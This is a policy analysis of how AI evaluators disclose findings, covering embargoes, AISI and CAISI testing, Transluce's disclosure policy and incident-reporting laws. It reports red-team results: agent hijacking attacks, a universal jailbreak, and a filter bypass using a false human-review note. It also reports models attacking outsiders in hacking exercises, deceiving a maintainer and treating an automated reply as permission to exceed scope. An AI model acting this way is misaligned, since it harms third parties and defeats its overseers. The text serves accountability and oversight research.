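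The best embargo length depends heavily on *a*, the daily loss while the flaw is secret. AI could raise *a* by helping more attackers find the flaw independently. If *a* rises from 1 to 4, the best embargo in this example falls to 25 days. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) notes that coordinated disclosure assumes discovery is scarce, and cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. AI agents now find flaws in large numbers, and the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. But Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change so far in the time from report to fix or from disclosure to attack, so the case for much shorter deadlines still rests mostly on forecasts.

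#### What happened to real patches

In 2010 Arora and Telang, with Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang, tested the incentive in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities, and compared how quickly vendors patched before and after disclosure. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If the chance before disclosure were a constant 1% per day, the average wait would fall from 100 days to about 40. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than others.

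This is good evidence that vendors respond to publicity, though the researchers could not assign disclosure at random. Someone who finds a flaw may publish it partly because a patch seems close, which would make the effect of publicity look larger than it is. The data are also more than twenty years old.

Newer figures are compatible with the model but don't test it. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) found 365 vulnerabilities that were patched only after disclosure. The median delay was 13.3 days, and a quarter took more than 42 days. These figures exclude flaws that vendors patched in time or never patched, so they don't measure how long users are typically exposed. *X.js* (2026) studied packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a browser. Up to 2018, 70% of the advisories for these packages had no recorded patch, compared with 6% in 2026. The typical gap between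 patch and advisory also shrank, from 162 days to between one and five. Patches and advisories now appear at nearly the same time, as in the best row of the example, although better record-keeping may explain some of the change.

Project Zero disputes one of the model's assumptions. It believes that publishing a small number of unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, because each report usually covers only one step of a working attack. If so, *b* is not much larger than *a*, and vendors have little to fear from attackers after publication. Vendors hurry anyway, so they must have another motive, and embarrassment seems the most likely one. This matters for AI because a developer may fear bad publicity about its model even if no attacker can use the information.

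### The September 2025 disclosures

Government testers were finding vulnerabilities in AI products before the July 2026 incident. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of flaws that CAISI and AISI had found in their systems.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. They could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's protections made the vulnerabilities useless. It then combined the vulnerabilities with a hijacking attack, which feeds an agent hostile instructions, and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

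AISI focused on safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to product changes and others to retrained filters. Both agencies also tested the filters on Claude. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how material could get past an early version of the filters if a false note claimed that a human had reviewed it. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting around a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. Anthropic redesigned the filter's architecture in response instead of blocking that method.

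Coordinated disclosure worked well for users here. The testers reported the flaws to the people who could fix them, who fixed at least one almost immediately. Both companies had also let the testers try prototypes of their safeguards.

The agencies, however, published almost nothing of their own. AISI put out a short post on the same day that contained no findings and referred readers to the companies' accounts. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, did the same 13 days later in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). AISI's post did not include the agency's verdict that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger, which OpenAI reported in its own words.

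| | Companies | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers found | Several flaws, described in general terms | No findings |
| How serious it was | A success rate of about 50% for one attack | No assessment |
| What happened next | Selected fixes | "Concrete security improvements", with a link |
| What remained unfixed | No list | No list |

The medical comparisons were possible because the FDA had written its own letters. Here, there is no public document from the finder to check the two companies' accounts against, though the companies may have left out nothing important. OpenAI wrote that "some" of AISI's reports led to one kind of fix and "some" to another, so a reader can't tell whether every report led to a fix. Anthropic mentioned an effective jailbreak that it was still using to improve its safeguards, which could mean that the jailbreak still worked.

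The need to keep attack methods secret is a weak explanation for the agencies' silence. OpenAI had already described the ChatGPT Agent attack in outline. CAISI could have published the number of flaws it reported, their severity, the dates and how many remained unfixed without helping anyone exploit them. Project Zero publishes roughly this information for every vendor.

### Whom to tell

A flaw in one AI model often affects others, and it can be unclear whom to tell. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports on a workshop where Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, spoke about his work in both software security and AI. He said software testers had rules about whom to tell and when, but when he found a flaw in an AI model, he wrote a paper and posted it online.

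In 2025, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed a fuller system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It would include standard flaw reports and rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes at AI companies that legally protect people who report in good faith, and shared infrastructure for sending each report to everyone the flaw affects.

The following year many of them built part of the third proposal. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 existing channels for reporting AI problems. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Some accepted only security vulnerabilities, and others only incidents. The form they built accepts any "flaw", defined as a condition or behaviour that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A person can fill it in once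 and send the report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases.

Project Zero refuses by default to share its reports with third parties because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks of embargoed information and slower fixes. CERT/CC instead informs anyone it trusts who can contribute, often including vendors whose products don't have the flaw. For AI, CERT/CC's approach seems better when the same jailbreak probably works on several models. If an evaluator tells only the company whose model it tested, that company's competitors stay exposed without knowing it.

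### Transluce separates vulnerabilities from behaviour

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has gone further than most in adapting these rules. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, divides what its researchers find into two categories. (An evaluators' standard called AEF-1 requires such a policy.)

To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible and widely considered undesirable, malicious actors must be able to use it to do concrete harm soon, and a specific technical fix must be feasible. Ordinary software flaws usually qualify, as do a few severe safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless the two agree on a longer period and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw.

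Transluce mostly studies behavioural flaws, including deception, manipulation, flattery of users and evaluation awareness. Developers have no general claim to advance notice of these flaws. Transluce decides case by case, considering whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the embargo, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. It recognises that publication may help consumers choose a safer product.

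The division is sensible, but the third condition for a security vulnerability conflicts with one of Transluce's own examples, the universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak may be extremely dangerous and have no complete fix, in which case it would not meet the definition. Transluce could still withhold the details under a separate exception for information likely to do more harm than good. That exception has no time limit, so the most dangerous findings may have no firm deadline for publication.

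The 60 days also apply only to systems the public can already use. For a flaw in an unreleased model, the natural deadline is the release, because no customer is at risk before then, and a developer that hasn't fixed the flaw by that point has chosen to sell the model with it.

Two other exceptions concern Transluce's relations with developers. Under one, any non-disclosure agreement it has signed takes precedence, and Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of its policy as far as the contract allows. Evaluators who sign such agreements often have the deepest access, so this exception could greatly weaken the deadline in the cases where Transluce has learned the most.

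Transluce may also withhold advance notice from a developer that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers or that offers them no legal protection. Developers value notice, so this gives them a reason to treat researchers fairly. For a real security flaw, though, withholding notice would put the developer's users at risk. It is easier to defend for behavioural findings, where a few weeks' notice protects the company's reputation more than its users' security. A government body that depends on the developer for access could hardly use this sanction.

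### When there is nothing to patch

An embargo on a software flaw can end once a patch is released, because the reason for secrecy is gone. Mythos 5's tendency to attack strangers has no equivalent fix. Anthropic's experiments produced explanations and partial remedies, but no corrected version of the model.

In the model above, an embargo helps because it gives the vendor time to finish a patch. If no patch is coming, the decision depends only on whether people lose more per day before publication or after it. For a jailbreak recipe, they probably lose more after it, so the details should stay private. For most behavioural flaws, they probably lose more before it, because an embargo keeps people who could protect themselves from learning that they should. The agent in AISI's report deceived a software maintainer unprompted, so nobody needed the report to cause such deception, but maintainers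 who had read it could look harder at sudden offers of code from strangers.

A successor model, which developers can argue is the patch, does not help customers who keep using the old one, and Mythos 5.1 was only a partial improvement. An embargo that lasts until the next model is ready would also return control of the publication date to the developer.

A developer may be able to add a filter or a monitor within days as a partial remedy, even if retraining takes months. A short embargo for that purpose is much like an ordinary one. The evaluator should ask what the developer will deploy and when, and publish if the date passes.

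There are also good reasons to wait besides repairing the model. People whom an agent has deceived, or whose systems it has entered, should hear about it privately before publication, and they may need time to change passwords. These steps usually take days. Anthropic published three days after contacting the organisations its models had broken into. An evaluator that can't find a victim should not wait indefinitely, because publication may be the only way to reach them.

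Material that agents leave online is a more urgent problem. Agents left working accounts on GitHub, and if a report had described the accounts before GitHub removed them, other people could have used them too. This case comes closest to the original justification for an embargo, because someone can fix the problem and publishing too early would make it worse. That justification ends when the host confirms that the material is gone.

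The time for checking facts is harder to limit, since there is always one more thing to check. A developer needs a few days to confirm the model version, the number of runs and what its own logs show. It doesn't need to establish the cause before disclosing the incident. Anthropic was still revising its explanation of the July break-ins six weeks after its first report. A fixed period of perhaps one or two weeks would be enough to check the facts, and the developer could publish its analysis whenever it was ready.

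Some details should stay out of the report for longer, or permanently. Transluce may withhold some of its attack strings so that it can later test whether the developer has fixed the general problem or only the published examples. The need to withhold those strings does not entitle the developer to delay publication of the finding.

When to notify a developer is a separate question from how long to wait before publishing. In July, AISI could have told OpenAI on the first day without delaying publication, and OpenAI could have searched its own records in the meantime. CERT/CC forwards reports as soon as practical for much the same reason.

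AISI could also borrow from Project Zero's trial and tell the public within a week that an incident had happened, which developers' models were involved and when a full report would follow. Publishing the date would make it hard to change without anyone noticing. But Willis defended early announcements partly by arguing that the existence of a vulnerability no longer surprises or alarms anyone. That is far from true of an AI agent attacking real people, and a bare announcement might cause a week of speculation about a company that could not yet respond. For an incident as serious as the one in July, it would probably be better to publish the basic facts within a week, as AISI did, and announce a date for the rest.

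## Access, contracts and law: what an evaluator is free to publish

A publication deadline is of little use if publishing a finding the developer dislikes would do the evaluator too much harm. That risk depends mostly on who chooses the evaluator, who pays it and who can end the arrangement. The best causal evidence on this is a two-year field experiment on pollution audits that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

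### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper: a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports.

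Everyone involved thought the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Some auditors were apparently making up readings.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
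2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

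The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same engineers to some of those plants too, without warning the auditors, so that they could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, which probably drew less attention from the regulator than much lower readings would have. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

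Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. An evaluator's good reputation is therefore limited protection if its incentives are bad.

The main weakness is that the researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They had some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. The study doesn't prove that either random assignment or a central pool works on its own.

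### How far this applies to government testers

Taxpayers fund AISI, so, as in the Gujarat reform, the evaluator isn't paid by the companies it evaluates. But a plant under the reform could not dismiss its auditor, while a developer can decline to give AISI its next model. This gives developers some of the leverage that plants had when they paid their auditors. If future access depends on how a developer feels about the last report, public funding removes only some of the pressure on AISI.

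Random assignment would be hard to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas very few organisations can safely test a leading AI model with its cyber classifiers switched off. A public body could still assign private evaluators to developers, or rotate them, so that a developer couldn't choose a lenient one.

An outsider could more easily re-examine a random fifth of AISI's test runs every year, including those in which nothing seemed to go wrong. This would be more informative than calling in a reviewer only after a scandal. It would also catch mistakes that favour the evaluator, which matters because AISI investigates its own tests.

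However, a pollution reading has a true value that an engineer can measure again. There is no similar way to check whether "deceived" is a fairer word than "sent inaccurate messages". Repeat checks would expose an invented or missing result, but wouldn't reliably expose a finding worded too gently. Softening and omission seem much more likely at AISI than the fabrication that Duflo and colleagues found, so the 80% figure shouldn't be applied to AI.

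The experiment also didn't address plants that filed no audit. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit one risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, yet 26% to 36% of the plants in each group submitted nothing in a given year, some because they had closed or disputed their eligibility. British law, by contrast, doesn't require AI developers to take part.

### Mythos 5.1: released without AISI testing

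Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access (cited in The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

Why Anthropic left AISI out is unclear, because the company gave no public explanation. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the company's release post, which described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations". Anthropic added that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

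The British government did not criticise Anthropic in public. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the Cabinet Office responded that AISI still worked closely with industry, "including Anthropic", and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. But the Financial Times reported that officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

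The restriction to American organisations is at most a partial explanation. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, pointed out that Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, yet AISI was able to test it. Neither side explained the difference. Later that month, it became public that the White House wanted an American review first, for other models as well.

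AISI lost the chance to test Mythos 5.1 before release, but later included it in the experiments it published on 23 October. A year earlier, Anthropic had given government testers access at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information, and it changed its safeguards in response to their findings. Testing after launch can find the same flaws, but only once customers are using the model.

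Anthropic didn't have to give reasons for refusing, and that matters more for AISI's independence than what the reasons were. If a developer can refuse without explanation, AISI's staff can't tell whether a critical report contributed to the refusal. They may write their next report more cautiously, even if the developer never meant to pressure them.

One remedy is to make testing compulsory, as the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued after the release of Mythos 5.1. He said that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth". A British law could make AISI testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would be much harder to apply to Mythos 5.1, an American model that only American organisations can use.

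### GPT-6 Astra: two accounts of the same testing

OpenAI gave AISI its new model, GPT-6 Astra, before releasing it on 3 September. AISI tested whether the model would attack outsiders during simulated hacking exercises, using the same 100 scenarios it later ran on Anthropic's models. OpenAI summarised the results on release day in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model. AISI published its own account 25 days later in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, with a technical report by Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026).

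| | OpenAI's section on AISI's tests, 3 September | AISI's technical report, 28 September |
|---|---|---|
| How often Astra attacked outsiders | 60 of 499 runs (12%) | 29% of runs reached the most severe stage |
| After a clearer statement of scope | 2 of 500 runs | 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50, in the ten scenarios most likely to trigger attacks |
| Earlier OpenAI models | No comparison | 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5 |
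| Permission | Astra often asked, and sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply | The same, with a breakdown and examples of its reasoning |
| Cyber classifiers | No mention that they were off | Off; they would probably have blocked much of the behaviour |

The system card's figure in the first row is less than half of AISI's, but it comes from an earlier version of the test. AISI then made the simulations more realistic, gave the AI running them more chances to correct its mistakes, and improved how it measured whether Astra had noticed that the simulations were fake.

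The higher figure in the more realistic version is weak evidence against the reassuring explanation that Astra attacked only because it recognised the simulation. The evidence is weak because AISI changed several things at once and the two documents may not count the same behaviour. Souly and colleagues accept that awareness of the simulation may have contributed. They also found that Astra's arguments that it was in a simulation were sometimes wrong. It once dismissed a file fingerprint as synthetic on the grounds that it had 63 characters, when it had 64.

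Both documents describe Astra's odd way of asking for permission to go outside the exercise. Whenever it asked, the software replied, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". In the ten scenarios most likely to trigger attacks, Astra asked at least once in 82% of runs and treated this reply as permission in 44%, sometimes after noting that the message was automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked.

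#### The missing comparison

The most important omission from OpenAI's account was AISI's comparison with earlier models. At the top of the system card, OpenAI said Astra was "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and better at staying within its authorised scope. But in AISI's test, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of simulations, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

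OpenAI had evidence for its claim. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results may be right. Astra could behave better in ordinary coding work, where most tasks have a legitimate solution, and worse when it is stuck, as in AISI's exercises, which began after every legitimate attempt had failed. However, during the first 25 days, someone who read only the system card would have learned that Astra sometimes attacked outsiders, but not that it did so more often than its predecessor.

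AISI's report doesn't give the dates of its runs on the older models, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could have included the comparison at first. OpenAI could have added it afterwards. The card's change log lists six updates in September, the last dated the day after AISI published. One is about newer versions of OpenAI's own alignment tests, but none concerns AISI's results.

OpenAI's account did include unflattering details, though, such as the fake identities and the malicious code. It left out that the classifiers were off, even though mentioning this would have made its product look better. It also published AISI's finding that Astra could control the content of its written reasoning on 93% of samples, up from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a problem for monitoring the model by reading that reasoning.

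The system card and AISI's report together are much more useful than the card alone. AISI was evidently free to publish a comparison that contradicted the developer's headline. However, neither its report on Astra nor its later report on Mythos 5 describes what the developer could review, redact or delay.

#### Time to test, and access afterwards

A developer can also limit what an evaluator publishes by giving it too little time. AISI did not finish its tests of how well monitors could catch Astra while it worked as an agent, and according to the system card, limited time reduced the depth of its analysis. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had three days and could see the model's reasoning for only two of them. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

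A longer testing period would help. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a US executive order of 2 June that asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. That is ten times as long as Apollo had, though the government reportedly shortened the period from 90 days after lobbying.

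AISI does not seem to have lost access to OpenAI's models because of its criticism. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports another round of testing with cyber safeguards disabled. This is encouraging, but it is one developer's response to one report, and OpenAI was free to respond differently.

### Who controls the text

Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published its testing agreements. Britain has published memoranda of understanding with several developers, but these are non-binding statements of cooperation and don't settle who can edit a test report. Readers must mostly infer how much control the evaluator and the developer each have over a report from what they have published.

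| Arrangement | Wording | Redaction | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI on the July incident | AISI | No known developer control | AISI |
| AISI and CAISI findings, September 2025 | The companies, in their own posts | Terms not public | The companies published first or on the same day |
| AISI on GPT-6 Astra | Each side for its own text | Terms not public | OpenAI on release day, AISI later |
| METR's older terms with Anthropic | METR, subject to a veto | Anthropic | Anthropic could block publication |
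| METR staff inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | METR | Anthropic, for certain sensitive findings | No Anthropic veto |
| Transluce's policy | Transluce | Transluce, unless a contract differs | Usually within 60 days for security flaws, unless a contract differs |
| Frontier Model Forum's guidance | No rule | No rule | No rule |

The last row is the industry's own guidance. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists independent judgment among the marks of an effective assessment, but it mainly covers an assessor's freedom to choose methods and challenge assumptions. An assessor could have that freedom and still be unable to publish.

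The Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary" and to keep confidentiality agreements. This is reasonable for model weights, which would be disastrous to leak, but less so for an incident. The developer may be the only one who knows what information exists, and the evaluator can't easily show that it needs a document it has never heard of. The Forum leaves protocols for sharing findings to future work, though it presents its guidance as a description of its members' current practice and not as a standard.

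The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testers, has produced a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency, and requires the disclosure policy that Transluce adopted. If enough good evaluators insist on the same conditions, a developer will find it harder to choose one that asks for less. Duflo and colleagues describe the opposite situation in Gujarat, where an audit firm could win business by gaining a reputation for leniency. But AEF-1 can't require a developer to hire an evaluator that follows it, and any non-disclosure agreement Transluce has signed overrides its disclosure policy.

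Government evaluators can publish more freely when they don't need the developer's permission. In autumn 2025, CAISI published a detailed and unflattering evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, within days of a post about OpenAI and Anthropic that contained no findings. Anyone could download the DeepSeek models, so the company could not withdraw access. Rivalry with China may also explain the difference, and CAISI had no comparable embargoed flaws to protect. Still, the contrast fits the idea that evaluators publish less when they depend on a developer for access.

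AISI is independent of developers, but it is part of a government department, so it isn't independent of ministers. No statute gives it a right to publish. A developer that wanted to delay a report could complain to a minister who was negotiating with it about investment. Nothing suggests this happened in 2026, but a rule that protected AISI only from developers would still allow it.

### What developers must report by law

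By December 2026 the European Union and California required developers to report some serious incidents, and New York was about to. Britain had no equivalent law.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | How fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | No automatic publication |
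| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Probably summaries, since the amended law largely follows California's |
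| United Kingdom | No one | No one | No deadline | Whatever AISI or the developer chooses to publish |

None of these laws requires the evaluator to report an incident. An incident at an evaluator is covered only if it meets the law's definition and the developer learns of it. The developer's deadline normally runs from the day it discovers the incident, so an evaluator that waits six days to tell the developer, as AISI did with OpenAI, also delays any report to the authorities.

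#### The European Union

The AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets a deadline for the first report according to the harm:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
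- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Staged reports suit AI incidents because a developer can give the facts first and the causes later.

The attack that AISI disclosed in August would probably not have met the reporting threshold, because the maintainer rejected the malicious code and AISI found no serious harm. A report would have been much more likely if the code had gone into a widely used project. The threshold is therefore poorly suited to near misses, which can reveal just as much about a model as successful attacks.

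Under the code, developers who give outside evaluators' reports to the AI Office should also respect existing confidentiality obligations and let the evaluators control the publication of their findings. Nothing in the American laws comes as close to protecting an evaluator's freedom to publish. But the existing obligations can include the contract that restricts what the evaluator may publish.

#### California and New York

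SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. This counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Mythos 5's behavior in July nearly fit the fourth kind of incident, but it deceived open-source developers, not Anthropic, and ignored AISI's controls. Anthropic therefore probably had no duty to report the attack to California. The definition looks too narrow, because a model that deceives outsiders may be at least as worrying as one that deceives its developer.

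California lets members of the public report incidents, so an evaluator, or someone like Demir, the student who caught the attack, could file a report. The state exempts these reports from its public records law. Confidentiality may encourage developers to be candid, and it also protects the details in some reports that attackers could use. The drawback is that a company can tell the authorities everything and still tell the public very little, as the drug companies' press releases show.

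Two other provisions of SB 53 might help readers. One bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The other requires developers who redact a required safety document to describe and justify the redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows. Neither covers the omissions in the August accounts very well, but the redaction rule would be easy to apply to evaluators' reports too.

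New York's 72-hour deadline will be much shorter than California's usual 15 days. This is an improvement if the first report can be incomplete. If a developer treats that report as final, it may give an untested explanation, as Anthropic did in July.

#### The United Kingdom

AISI published its account of the July incident voluntarily, and Anthropic and OpenAI chose to respond, since no British statute required them to. Because AISI is part of government, the public can request more information under the Freedom of Information Act. But the Act has exemptions for commercial interests, national security and information that a public body already plans to publish, and all three could apply to a test of an unreleased model.

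According to Jones, Labour MP Alex Sobel planned to present a private member's bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, in September. It would ban anyone in Britain from building superintelligent AI and require ministers to watch for systems that might lead to it. Even if the bill passed, its main provisions would not settle whether AISI can publish an adverse report about an existing model.
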